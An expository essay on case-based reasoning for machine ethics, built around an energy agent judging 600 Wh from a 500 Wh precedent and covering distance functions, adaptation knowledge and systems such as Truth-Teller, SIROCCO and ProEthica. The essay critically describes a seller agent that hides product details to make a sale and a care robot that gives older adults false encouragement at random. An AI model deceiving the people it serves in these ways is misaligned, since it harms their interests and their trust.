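# Case-based reasoning for ethical decisions in agents: distance functions and adaptation knowledge

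## How an agent judges a new action from past cases

Case-based reasoning is an artificial intelligence method that solves a new problem by finding a similar past problem and reusing its solution. Some researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines a procedure for acting ethically, have applied the method to moral decisions. Their reasoner is part of an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The agent has a collection of cases, called a case base. Each case records a situation, an action in that situation and a verdict on the action, which is either a label, such as "ethical" or "unethical", or a score. When the agent considers a new action, it looks for a similar case and applies that case's verdict to the new action.

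Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, use a small example to show why judging a new action from past cases is hard. An agent consumed 500 watt-hours (Wh) of energy in some situation, and the action was judged "ethical". In a new situation that the reasoner counts as similar, the agent proposes to consume 600 Wh. Chaput and colleagues ask how anyone could translate the difference between 600 and 500 into ethical impact, meaning effects on what matters morally, such as welfare or fair shares, and they leave the question open. They raise the example as an objection to the Casuist BDI-Agent, a design by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009), and their own agents, which share out energy in a simulated smart grid, learn from rewards instead.

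The objection is that the reasoner needs two kinds of knowledge that the cases do not supply. One is a distance function, which takes two cases and returns a smaller number the more alike they are. The other is adaptation knowledge, what the reasoner must know to change an old verdict to fit a different case.

### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994) became the standard description of the method. In one of its examples, a patient reminds a physician of someone he treated two weeks earlier. If the two patients share important symptoms, and not just hair colour, the physician can start from the earlier diagnosis and treatment.

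The physician remembers a problem and a solution. An agent making ethical decisions also needs to know how ethical the old action was, so Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee add an outcome to each case, which records an ethical evaluation. For the energy agent, the problem might include the hour, the energy available to the neighbourhood and the needs of other households. The solution is consuming 500 Wh, and the outcome is "ethical".

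Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. To retrieve, the agent identifies the features that describe the new problem, collects the stored cases that are similar enough and chooses the best match. An exact match is usually unavailable because there are so many possible actions. Chaput and colleagues point out that an agent that can consume any whole number of watt-hours from 0 to 1,000 has 1,001 possible actions. If it must also decide how much energy to buy, on the same scale, it has 1,001 × 1,001, or just over a million. A case base will cover a tiny fraction of these actions, and an even smaller fraction of the combinations of actions and situations. So the agent needs a distance function and a retrieval threshold, the largest distance at which an old case still counts as similar.

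In the reuse step, the agent turns the old verdict into a proposed verdict on 600 Wh. In the revise step, it tests the proposal, perhaps by acting on it and observing the results or by asking a teacher, and repairs it if it was wrong. The results can take months to appear, as with some medical treatments that Aamodt and Plaza mention. The system can keep such a case in the meantime but has to mark it as unevaluated. An agent that takes 600 Wh may likewise have to wait to find out whether a neighbour went short.

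Finally, the agent retains the 600 Wh action and its verdict as a new case that it can find in later searches. Failures are worth storing too, because they help the agent avoid repeating mistakes.

Careless reuse does more harm when the agent retains the results. Suppose the agent copies the verdict "ethical" from a 500 Wh case to a 600 Wh case and stores the result before anyone has checked it. The next week it proposes 700 Wh, finds the 600 Wh case close by and copies the verdict again. After a few more small steps like these, it is consuming 1,000 Wh based on a verdict about 500 Wh.

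### Relevance and transfer

In some tasks, an agent can reuse a past solution by copying it. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of simple classification, a "trivial" type of reuse in which the system treats the differences between two cases as irrelevant and gives the new case the class of the old one. An ethical reasoner with two labels resembles a classifier, so it could be built the same way. If using 500 Wh was ethical, it would label 600 Wh ethical too, because the two amounts are close.

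Other systems take the differences between cases into account. They use operators that transform an old solution into a new one, and they can index these operators by those differences. Aamodt and Plaza's example is CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, which has rules that specify, roughly, how to change the old explanation when the new patient differs from the old one in a particular way. An ethical counterpart would be a rule linking a difference between cases to a change in verdict, such as "if the new action consumes more and supplies are short, lower the score".

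The distance function cannot determine whether a past verdict should change for a new action, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a household used 500 Wh in the old case and would use 600 Wh in the new one, and the two situations match in every recorded feature. If the agent measures distance as the difference in watt-hours divided by 1,000, the cases are 0.1 apart. With a retrieval threshold of 0.15, the agent rightly retrieves the old case, since it is hard to think of a more relevant precedent. The distance is 0.1 in each of the following situations, but the verdict may differ. If the neighbourhood has surplus solar power that would otherwise go to waste, the extra 100 Wh harms nobody and the verdict stands. If 500 Wh was exactly the household's fair share and every watt-hour beyond it comes from a neighbour who is running short, the verdict plausibly flips. If the household is heating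 a sick person's room and 500 Wh was barely enough, the verdict could even improve.

A distance function that jumps when consumption passes the fair share would put the 500 Wh case outside the threshold and stop the agent from copying the wrong verdict. But to write such a function, the designer would need to know where the fair share lay and that passing it mattered morally, which is the missing adaptation knowledge. The agent would also have no verdict on 600 Wh, when the right one was "unethical".

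Adaptation knowledge can't replace a good distance function either. A rule that subtracts 0.2 from the score for each 100 Wh above the fair share produces a meaningless result if the agent applies it to a score from a sunny July noon to judge an action on a January evening.

Engineers met the same gap in problems unrelated to ethics. Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, separate the retrieval distance between two problems from the adaptation distance, the effort it takes to make the old solution fit. Practitioners commonly assume that the most similar case is the easiest to adapt, but several researchers have doubted this. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report that the underlying idea, that similar problems have similar solutions, holds in expectation for simple scenarios and that experience supports it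 in many real domains. Even where it holds in expectation, neighbouring cases can have opposite answers, which is a particular concern for an ethical reasoner.

*Social Practices* (2022) gives an everyday example in which a stored case matches the present one almost perfectly, except that in the stored case it was 8:50 and the driver was late. The first step in that case was to drive very fast. In the present case the driver still has time and should take more care, although only one parameter has changed.

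Legal philosophers distinguish the question of when two cases are similar from the question of why the earlier decision should affect the later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* treats the two separately, and discusses a ruling that a woman's consent to sex is invalid if the man was impersonating her husband. Whether the ruling extends to a man who impersonates her boyfriend depends on the reason behind it. If the point was that marriage involves sharing physical intimacy with one particular person, the reason also covers other close relationships. If the point was that the deception drew her into adultery, an act of a different kind from the one she agreed to, the analogy fails, even though the situations are very similar.

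The energy case has the same structure. At least while the surplus lasts, someone who knows that 500 Wh was ethical because there was a surplus can judge 600 Wh much better than someone who knows only the label "ethical".

### Why start from cases

People hesitate to replace cases with a written principle of fair energy use, though that may seem simpler, partly because of what happened on a US National Commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked with the commission in the mid-1970s. Its eleven members were five scientists and six lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists, and many onlookers expected them to disagree widely. Toulmin (1982) recalls in *Equity and Principles* that they came close to agreement on almost everything, so long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. They disagreed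 when they asked which principles justified their conclusions. The Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin took this to mean that they were surer of their particular judgments, for example about consent in research with five-year-olds, than of any principle that justified them.

Casuistry is the traditional name for moral reasoning by analogy from settled "paradigm" cases to unsettled ones. Toulmin and Albert Jonsen defended it at length in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Jonsen's *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991) describes how the casuist places a new case in a series of similar ones and uses its likenesses to the paradigm, and its differences from it, to guide the judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives the example of surrogate motherhood, where the question is whether the contract is more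 like hiring a babysitter, which is clearly acceptable, or more like paying a prostitute, which is less clearly so. According to the entry, Jonsen and Toulmin favor relying on cases today because, where people disagree deeply about moral theory, moral reasoning may have to depend more on the cases they agree on.

Arras (1994), in *Principles and Particularity*, describes an ethicist who tells hospital staff what a Kantian would do and what a utilitarian would do. This advice is not much use to a doctor who has not yet chosen between the two theories.

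Common-law courts also build on particular decisions. A later court must either follow a binding precedent or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that supports a narrower ruling. The parallel with ethical agents is limited, however. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* stresses that a precedent binds even a judge who disagrees with it, whereas a person who reasons by analogy wants help in making the best decision now. Designers of an ethical agent would presumably want it to reason by analogy, because an agent bound by precedent could have to repeat a mistaken verdict.

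It is unclear how far the committee's success carries over to machines, partly because Toulmin's evidence is one participant's account of one body, and he was arguing for a conclusion. The encyclopedia's entry on moral reasoning explains a deeper problem using what the philosopher Shelly Kagan called the additive fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a factor which makes a certain difference in one pair of cases must make the same difference in every other pair. An extra 100 Wh might not matter at noon but matter a great deal in the evening. The entry concludes that anyone who reasons from cases must rely, at least implicitly, on some organising judgments about how factors combine.

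The commissioners could presumably already judge which differences between a five-year-old and an adult mattered for consent, and roughly how much, without first agreeing on a principle. A program has to be given this ability or learn it.

### Between written rules and learned behaviour

Chaput and colleagues classify machine ethics research by how designers build ethics into the agent. Top-down designers formalise principles from moral philosophy and have the agent follow them. People can read the rules and can sometimes prove that the agent will obey them. But rules can conflict. For example, if a drone can stop only one of two missiles, one heading for a hospital and the other for a military building, it cannot obey both a rule to protect lives and a rule to protect the country's defences. Fixed rules also do not adapt when society's views change.

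In a bottom-up approach, designers let the agent learn from examples or from trial and error. GenEth, for instance, learns a logical formula from ethicists' decisions in particular situations. Designers don't have to program the behaviour by hand, but observers generally find it harder to predict what such an agent will do. If norms change, someone will probably have to assemble a new dataset and retrain the agent.

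Case-based reasoning falls in between, and Chaput and colleagues class the Casuist BDI-Agent as a hybrid. Aamodt and Plaza note that researchers regard the method as a subfield of machine learning, since the case base grows with every problem the system solves. Yet the system can keep each lesson as a concrete case, and general knowledge from the designers can support every step. The survey *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a different mixture, MoralDM, which applies explicit ethical rules and also compares the present scenario with resolved cases.

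A common reason for choosing cases, given by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, is that the method suits domains whose theory is weak or hard to formalise, and ethics is surely one of them. But Aamodt and Plaza say that transforming an old solution to fit a new problem requires a strong model of the domain. So a designer who chose cases for lack of a theory of fair energy use still needs a piece of that theory as soon as the agent asks for 600 Wh. The piece may be small, since a rule about the next 100 Wh on a winter evening is much less than a theory of distributive justice. The practicality of the approach depends heavily on whether designers can get enough rules of that size without first settling the theory.

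## Recording situations, actions and verdicts

Before an agent can compare anything with the 500 Wh case, its builder has to decide what to record about that case. The record could be as short as "evening, 500 Wh, ethical". It could also include how much energy the neighbourhood had left, what the household needed the energy for, who got less than they needed and why the judge approved. If the builder leaves out the time and the neighbourhood's supply, a sunny noon in July and a cold evening in January can produce identical records, which no distance function can tell apart.

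Recording everything would not solve the problem, because the agent would still have to know which facts matter. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, connect this difficulty with particularism, the view that whether a feature matters morally, and in which direction, depends on the other features of the situation. They think case-based methods come closest to implementing particularism in a machine. But a builder who fixes the list of features in advance is guessing what will matter in situations nobody has seen yet. A household's medical needs, for example, might affect the verdict only when supplies are short.

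The builder also has to choose how to describe the action. If the agent stores labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" consumption, 500 Wh and 600 Wh may both count as medium, and the agent can't tell them apart. If the boundary between medium and high is 550 Wh, the same two amounts look like different kinds of action. Storing the quantity avoids both problems, but then the agent needs a measure of how much a 100 Wh difference matters.

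A builder can likewise store a verdict as a label or a score. An adaptation rule can adjust a score slightly, but it can only keep or flip a label. The builder can also store the reasons for the verdict.

Finally, someone has to supply the first verdicts, because the agent needs past cases to reason from. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that this is harder than labelling pictures, because philosophers dispute whether there are objective moral facts to check a verdict against, whereas there is a fact about whether a picture shows a giraffe. Builders have instead taken verdicts from the people an action affects, from survey respondents and from professional boards.

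### Acting first and scoring afterwards

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee based the Casuist BDI-Agent on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, a common model for programming agents. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it has committed to doing. A household's energy agent might believe that the flat is cold, desire that it be warm and intend to run the heater at six. The Casuist BDI-Agent stores all three along with the state of its surroundings, so two cases can differ in what the agent wanted even if the surroundings were the same.

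At each turn, the agent reads its beliefs, desires and intentions, senses its environment and searches the case base for a similar situation. If the action in that case was ethical, the agent repeats it. If the action was unethical, the agent chooses another based on its goals and circumstances. If it finds no similar case, it chooses an action based on its goals. It then acts, evaluates what happened and stores the situation, action and evaluation as a new case.

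An agent with no relevant experience acts before it has any ethical assessment of the action, and it learns that the action was wrong only after someone has suffered from it.

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee illustrate this with a seller agent whose only goal is to increase its income. A customer wants an item with properties a, b and c, but the shop has one with a, b and d. The seller finds no similar case, so it reasons from its goal. Hiding the item's details makes a sale more likely, so it hides them and sells the item. The buyer then reports on the purchase.

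The agent turns this report into a score, using a simple version of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure on balance. It adds up pleasure for everyone affected and subtracts displeasure, weighting each by how long it lasts:

score = Σ (pleasure × its duration) − Σ (displeasure × its duration)

The possible answers run in steps of 0.2 from "none" (0) to "very high" (1). The buyer reports average pleasure (0.6) of average duration (0.6), and high displeasure (0.8) of low duration (0.4). The example counts only the buyer, so the score is

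0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04.

In the designers' table, scores from 0 up to 0.2 mean "full unethical", the worst of five labels. Scores from 0.4 up to 0.6 mean "so so", and scores of 0.8 or more mean "full ethical".

The label does not fit a score of 0.04, which means that the buyer had slightly more pleasure than displeasure. By the theory behind the formula, the sale did a tiny amount of good. The mistake is that Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee treat the result as a number between 0 and 1, when for one person the subtraction can give anything from −1 to 1. Their table has no label for a negative score. If they had spread the labels over the full range, 0.04 would fall almost in the middle, at "so so". Instead, an action that affects nobody scores 0 and is labelled "full unethical", and one that gives someone average pleasure for an average time, with no displeasure, scores 0.36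 and is labelled "unethical".

Counting more people makes this problem worse. Suppose consuming 600 Wh gives a household 0.36 and causes each of ten neighbours very low displeasure (0.2) for a very short time (0.2). Each neighbour subtracts 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the total is 0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04, and the agent has no verdict to store.

Many people would still say that the seller acted wrongly, because it hid something the buyer needed to know. But the formula has no term for concealment. If the buyer never noticed the missing property, and reported very high pleasure of high duration and no displeasure, the score would be 0.8 and the same deception would be "full ethical". Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee nevertheless read into the stored case a general code of selling ethics, under which hiding an item's details to sell more is fully unethical. The code is reasonable, but a single buyer's report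 is little evidence for it, and the satisfied buyer's report would contradict it.

They do list two further considerations, the agent's responsibility for the action and how voluntary it was, and they cite an account on which ignorance or fear can make an action less voluntary. The calculation in the seller example uses neither. Since both concern how far the agent is answerable for what it did, they would not obviously account for the deception of a contented buyer.

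In the energy case, an agent of this design consumes 500 Wh again in a similar situation. It copies the stored action without considering other amounts, so it does not extend the verdict to 600 Wh. The loop has no rule for adapting the amount or the verdict.

In a sense this avoids the objection that Chaput and colleagues raised, but it creates another problem. A household that now has a sick person to keep warm gets 500 Wh when it needs 600, and a household whose fair share has shrunk to 300 Wh also takes 500. Two situations would have to count as similar only when exactly the same amount is right in both, and the agent would then rarely find a case it could use.

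The agent could still choose 600 Wh if it found no similar case or only an unethical one. It would then pick the amount based on its goals, consume the energy and evaluate the result later. After finding an unethical case, it is supposed to try a different action, but this is a weak constraint on quantities because 599 Wh counts as different from 600 Wh. The designers' pseudocode is weaker still, since it gives the same instruction for an unethical case as for no case and doesn't mention the rejected action. An agent programmed to follow it literally could repeat an action already found to be unethical.

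Another design could in principle give a verdict on 600 Wh in advance. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee (2009), in *An artificial neural network approach for creating an ethical artificial agent*, added a neural network to a BDI agent's reasoning. The network takes in several factors about an action and classifies it as permissible or not. But such a network normally learns from examples that already have verdicts, which again raises the question of who supplies the first ones. Classifying actions only as permissible or not also can't show that 600 Wh is slightly worse than 500 Wh.

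### Taking verdicts from a survey

The seller's designers got their verdicts from the person the agent had deceived. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues instead asked people beforehand, for a robot that helps older adults practise sorting their pills. Some people with memory problems find the task frustrating and may give up. When someone makes a mistake, the robot can assess it accurately or offer false encouragement to keep the person going.

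To find out which is acceptable, the team collected 100 responses from ordinary adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They also surveyed ethics experts, inviting 30 and receiving 22 valid responses. The lay answers became a set of cases for "folk morality". The expert answers became one set for each of five ethical theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. Someone chooses one of the six sets in advance, and the robot consults only that set.

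Each case records two features: whether the person's performance is acceptable or poor, and whether the person is calm or frustrated. That makes four possible situations, or 24 cases if all six sets are complete. Chen and colleagues provide for a similarity measure, such as the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between lists of feature values, but with so few situations the robot should always find an exact match.

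The team avoided having to judge unfamiliar situations by describing each situation with very few features. The robot cannot distinguish a misplaced vitamin from a double dose of heart medicine, a difference most people would probably consider before deciding whether to lie. The record also omits whether the person has asked for honest feedback. The team notes that a builder can add features if the case base is updated to match. However, each new two-valued feature doubles the number of situations, so ten features give 1,024. That is too many to ask a survey respondent about, and the robot would soon need a real distance function to handle situations missing from the case base.

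The team used the survey answers to assign a probability to each action in a case, instead of recording one approved action. The robot then picks an action at random, weighted by these probabilities, a method called "roulette wheel" selection. If 60% of respondents favoured false encouragement for a calm person who is doing acceptably, the robot would deceive such a person about six times in ten and tell the truth the other four.

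It is hard to see why this would be right. A 60–40 split shows that people disagree about the lie, not that lying is right 60% of the time, and quite possibly no respondent thinks it is. Someone who practised every day would get honest and dishonest feedback in identical circumstances, with no way of knowing which was which. The wheel gives the minority some influence, which it wouldn't have if the robot always followed the majority. But the minority in this example objects to being lied to, and lying somewhat less often doesn't meet that objection. Random choice makes much more sense for the robot's gestures, which Chen and colleagues also vary at random to keep it from becoming repetitive.

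The expert proportions are also rough. Each comes from at most 22 people, so one expert changing their mind would shift the probability of a lie by at least 4.5 percentage points.

Survey proportions hold information that a label lacks. If 80 of 100 residents approved of a household using 500 Wh on a winter evening and only 55 approved of 600 Wh, the builder of the energy agent could make a first estimate of how quickly approval falls as consumption rises. This would estimate how many people object, not how serious the wrong is, but the label "ethical" on the 500 Wh case provides neither estimate.

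Chen and colleagues were still implementing the robot's design when they described it, and had not tested it with users. They planned to study pill sorting with older adults and a game with a child, and to ask whether people found the robot's choices morally acceptable. The surveys recorded people's opinions of a described situation, and an older person who learns that the robot's praise for their own pill sorting was false might well judge the situation differently.

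### Recording the reasons

Cases in both of these designs leave out why an action was right. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, made reasons the main part of the record. Their program, Truth-Teller, compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a short text describing their similarities and differences.

A record in Truth-Teller lists the person who must decide, the person who would hear the truth and anyone else the decision affects. It describes how they are related, using a catalogue of about 80 relationships such as family member or customer. It then lists the possible actions and the reasons for each. One action is always to tell the truth, and another is to lie or stay silent. There may also be a third action. For example, a son who knows about his father's affair could speak to his father before deciding whether to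 tell his mother.

Every reason falls under one of four headings that McLaren and Ashley took from the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on lying: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The program also records whether a reason is altruistic, whether an ethical principle supports it and how critical the consequences are.

In one comparison, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months too old, and must decide whether to ignore it. The program first matches the reasons in the two cases. It pairs the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience with the other teams' claim to play by the rules because both reasons, though different, come under fairness.

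Next it compares the strength of the reasons. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it does better on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and worse on none. Victor's reason is stronger because a client trusts a lawyer more than opposing players trust a coach, the lawyer's duty is greater, and everything else is equal. If one reason had involved more trust and the other more altruism, with equally critical consequences, neither would have counted as stronger.

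Truth-Teller then produces arguments for both sides. Victor's duty of fairness is stronger, but Terry can set an example of honesty for children, and his reasons for speaking up are entirely unselfish, whereas Victor may also hope to earn his client's goodwill. The program doesn't conclude that either man should tell the truth. When it compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer asks for the address of his last surviving ex-wife, it reports that a life is at stake in only one of the cases and that the two are hard to compare.

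McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade 20 of these comparisons as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. They mixed in one text by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor, and did not tell the graders which texts were which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human texts averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human text on all three measures. In a second test, the ethicists graded five comparisons as a set, each pairing Victor's case with a different one, and the program averaged 6.7, 6.9 and 7.0.

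These are respectable marks for a program from 1995, but two human texts are too few for a fair comparison, and the people and the program never compared the same pair of cases. One of the graders, Carson Strong, had also devised the method of moral comparison that Truth-Teller was a step towards. The grades are for comparing cases, not for reaching verdicts. The program also started from formal records that already contained the relevant reasons, and identifying those reasons may be the hardest part for an agent in the real world.

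Several of the ethicists wanted the program to ask "what if" questions instead of treating the facts as fixed. The ethicists also doubted some of its abstract matches. One grader objected when it grouped a gain in professional status with a financial gain as "producing benefit". The energy agent would make the same mistake if it filed both heating a sick person's room and heating a swimming pool under "producing benefit", because two very different uses of 600 Wh would then look alike.

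Truth-Teller compares any two cases a person gives it. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, starts from one new case and searches for past cases and ethical principles that may be relevant. Its cases come from engineering, which has an established source of verdicts in the Board of Ethical Review, set up by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in 1954. The board has since published more than 650 opinions on how the society's code applies to particular circumstances. The society's president appoints the board's seven members, who are all licensed engineers. Unlike a buyer's feedback form or a survey percentage, the board's opinions include arguments for their verdicts, but they are one profession's judgments about its own code.

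McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define an ethical principle precisely enough for a program to deduce verdicts from it. For example, the duty to put public safety first doesn't specify how much risk is too much. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts of the case. SIROCCO defines each principle by its collected links. This is an extensional definition, which gives a concept's instances instead of a general formula.

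McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked these links and with a program that searched the full text of the cases. The complete SIROCCO was better than either at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem, so the links helped with retrieval. SIROCCO leaves it to the engineers and students who consult it to decide what the engineer in the problem ought to do.

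If the record of the 500 Wh case gives a solar surplus as the reason for the verdict, the agent can check whether the surplus covers the extra 100 Wh. If it doesn't, that reason no longer applies, but there could be some other reason to allow 600 Wh, so the agent needs more than the recorded reason to reach a new verdict.

McLaren and Ashley (2001), in *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows*, noticed that SIROCCO would do better on some problems to report that it had no relevant cases or codes to suggest. They gave it three rules for recognising such problems, and its advice improved overall. By contrast, when the seller agent finds no similar case, it does whatever serves its goals. An adviser can withhold advice more easily than an energy agent can avoid acting, because the energy agent must choose how much to consume, even if it chooses zero. But the energy agent could still fall back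 on a cautious default or ask someone.

Writing such detailed records takes a lot of work. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) builds on McLaren's approach and uses a large language model to draft them from the engineering board's opinions. Each record has nine components: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. For one opinion, about an engineer who used AI in design work, the model produced more than 130 entries, including 18 principles and 18 obligations. A person then reviewed the entries, changed five definitions, approved three new categories and adjusted one chain of causes.

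Retrieval seems to benefit from the extra structure. Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested on 119 cases whether the system could find the precedents that the board had cited. It found them at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection and did better than a method that compared whole sections of text. The multiple may be less impressive than it sounds. If random selection found 5% of the cited precedents, for instance, the system would find 15% to 40%. Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, reports a separate study in which evaluators with engineering training judged all five of the system's ways of presenting its analysis helpful.

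ProEthica users can look for precedents that share a principle, involve similar roles or differ in the action taken. The pill-sorting robot has two features, so it hardly needs such choices. When each record has 130 entries, almost any two cases will be alike in some respects and different in others, and the closest precedent depends on the weight given to each respect.

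## Choosing a distance between cases

The most common way to turn many differences between cases into one number is the weighted Euclidean distance. The builder describes each case by a list of numbers, one per feature, such as the load on the grid, the temperature outside and the energy consumed. To compare cases x and y, the agent takes the difference in each feature, squares it, multiplies it by that feature's weight, adds up the results and takes the square root:

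d(x, y) = √( Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two cases' values for feature i, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. Squaring makes one large difference count for more than several small ones with the same sum. With weights of 1, a single difference of 0.3 adds 0.09 under the root, while three differences of 0.1 add a total of 0.03.

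### Two cases with opposite verdicts

Suppose a household's agent is deciding whether to consume 600 Wh when the grid is at 90% of its capacity and it is 0 °C outside. Its case base holds two cases. In case A, the load was 88%, the temperature was 12 °C, and consuming 580 Wh was unethical. In case B, the load was 70%, the temperature was 1 °C, and consuming 500 Wh was ethical. The new case resembles A in the strain on the grid and B in the household's need for heat.

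If the builder uses percentage points, degrees and watt-hours, the differences from A are 2, 12 and 20, and the distance is √(4 + 144 + 400) = 23.4. The differences from B are 20, 1 and 100, which gives 102.0. The agent picks A and judges the action unethical. But nearly all of B's distance comes from the 100 Wh, which is a large number only because a watt-hour is a small unit. If the builder records energy in kilowatt-hours and load as a fraction, the 100 Wh becomes 0.1, temperature accounts for most of the distance, and B is much nearer than A.

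The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that increasing the scale of a feature increases its importance. A moral verdict should not depend on whether energy is measured in watt-hours or kilowatt-hours, so builders usually divide each difference by the feature's range. With ranges of 100 percentage points, 40 degrees and 1,000 Wh, the differences from A become 0.02, 0.3 and 0.02, and those from B become 0.2, 0.025 and 0.1. B is still nearer. If the builder then decides that load matters more and multiplies its squared difference by 4, A is nearer again.

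| How the builder measures | Distance to A (unethical) | Distance to B (ethical) | Verdict on 600 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points, °C, Wh | 23.4 | 102.0 | unethical |
| Load as a fraction, °C, kWh | 12.0 | 1.02 | ethical |
| Each feature divided by its range | 0.301 | 0.225 | ethical |
| Divided by range, load weighted by 4 | 0.303 | 0.413 | unethical |

The verdict depends on the weights the builder chooses. Any weight on load above about 2.01 puts A first, so it doesn't have to be as high as 4. Leaving all the weights at 1 is also a choice, because it makes a 40-degree difference in temperature count exactly as much as the difference between an idle grid and a full one.

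The ranges can also change the verdict if the builder takes them from the data. Suppose the temperatures in the case base run from −10 to 30 °C, and a faulty thermometer then records 50 °C in an unrelated case. The range grows from 40 to 60 degrees, so the 12-degree difference from A shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. A becomes the nearer case (0.202 against 0.224), and the verdict changes from "ethical" to "unethical". A builder can avoid this by fixing the ranges in advance.

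Some features are labels, such as the purpose of the energy use, and the agent can't subtract "cooking" from "heating". A simple rule is to count 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. After rescaling, though, 1 is the largest difference a feature can have, so a mismatch in purpose outweighs everything that separates the new case from A or B. The rule also puts heating as far from cooking as from warming a swimming pool. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe a more flexible method, in which the builder defines a similarity measure for each feature and then takes a weighted average. The builder could write a table in which heating is 0.2 from cooking and 0.9 from warming a pool, making a small moral judgment with each entry.

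The agent also needs a rule for which cases to retrieve. It can retrieve a fixed number of nearest cases, however distant they are, or only those within a threshold distance, in which case it sometimes retrieves none. A threshold has to be chosen for a particular set of weights. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.25, the agent retrieves only B, but giving load a weight of 4 puts both cases beyond that threshold, so it retrieves neither. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.35, it retrieves both, and their verdicts are opposite. If it weights each verdict by the inverse of the case's distance, "ethical" wins with 57% of the vote.

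The case base can help set the threshold. With equal weights, cases A and B are 0.338 apart and have opposite verdicts, so verdicts can reverse within that distance, and perhaps within a much shorter one. Researchers tend to neglect the threshold. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) reports that most work on a related problem, making a classifier treat similar people similarly, improves the distance measure but leaves the tolerance under-specified, which makes evaluations inconsistent.

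### Situations and actions

The distances above add differences in the situation to differences in the action. The load and the temperature are part of the situation, which the agent can't control, while the energy consumed is the action it is choosing. Economists have worked out what effect this distinction has.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed that people facing uncertainty choose acts that did well in similar problems. A case in their theory is a problem q, an act a and a result r. To evaluate act a in a new problem p, the decision maker goes through the cases in memory M in which they chose a, and adds up how good each result was, u(r), weighted by the similarity s of the two problems:

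U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r), summed over the cases (q, a, r) in M

This formula has nothing to offer on 600 Wh if the agent has only ever consumed 500 Wh and 580 Wh. No case contains the act, so its value is 0 by default, the same as for every other untried amount. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, point out that the problem is especially pronounced when an act involves a continuous quantity. Someone deciding whether to offer goods at a certain price will learn from earlier offers at nearby prices. They therefore replaced the similarity of problems with the similarity of problem-act pairs:

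U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) × u(r), summed over all cases (q, b, r) in M

Now every case counts, including those with a different act b. The theory is about choices and their results, but a builder can replace the results with verdicts. Let "ethical" be +1 and "unethical" −1, and let similarity be 1 minus the range-scaled distance. Then the value of 600 Wh is 0.775 − 0.699 = 0.076, slightly on the ethical side. With the heavier weight on load, it is 0.587 − 0.697 = −0.110, on the unethical side.

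The formula takes a sum, not an average, so ten cases with a similarity of 0.2 outweigh one with a similarity of 0.9. That may be reasonable if each case is new evidence about what works. But a case base might contain many mild afternoons because the agent was switched on in May, and these could outweigh the one cold evening that resembles the current one.

A builder could use two distances, one for situations and one for actions, each with its own threshold. This stops an exact match in the action from making up for a very different situation, so 600 Wh at noon in July would not count as a precedent for 600 Wh on a January evening. An agent comparing many amounts in the same situation also needs to compute the situation distance only once.

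Separate distances fail when the meaning of an action depends on the situation. Gilboa and Schmeidler give the example of a New York driver who keeps to the left and a London driver who keeps to the right. A distance that adds up the differences in place and side of the road puts these cases far apart, even though both drivers are on the wrong side. Similarly, consuming 600 Wh when the fair share is 500 Wh resembles consuming 360 Wh when the fair share is 300 Wh, because both households are 20% over.

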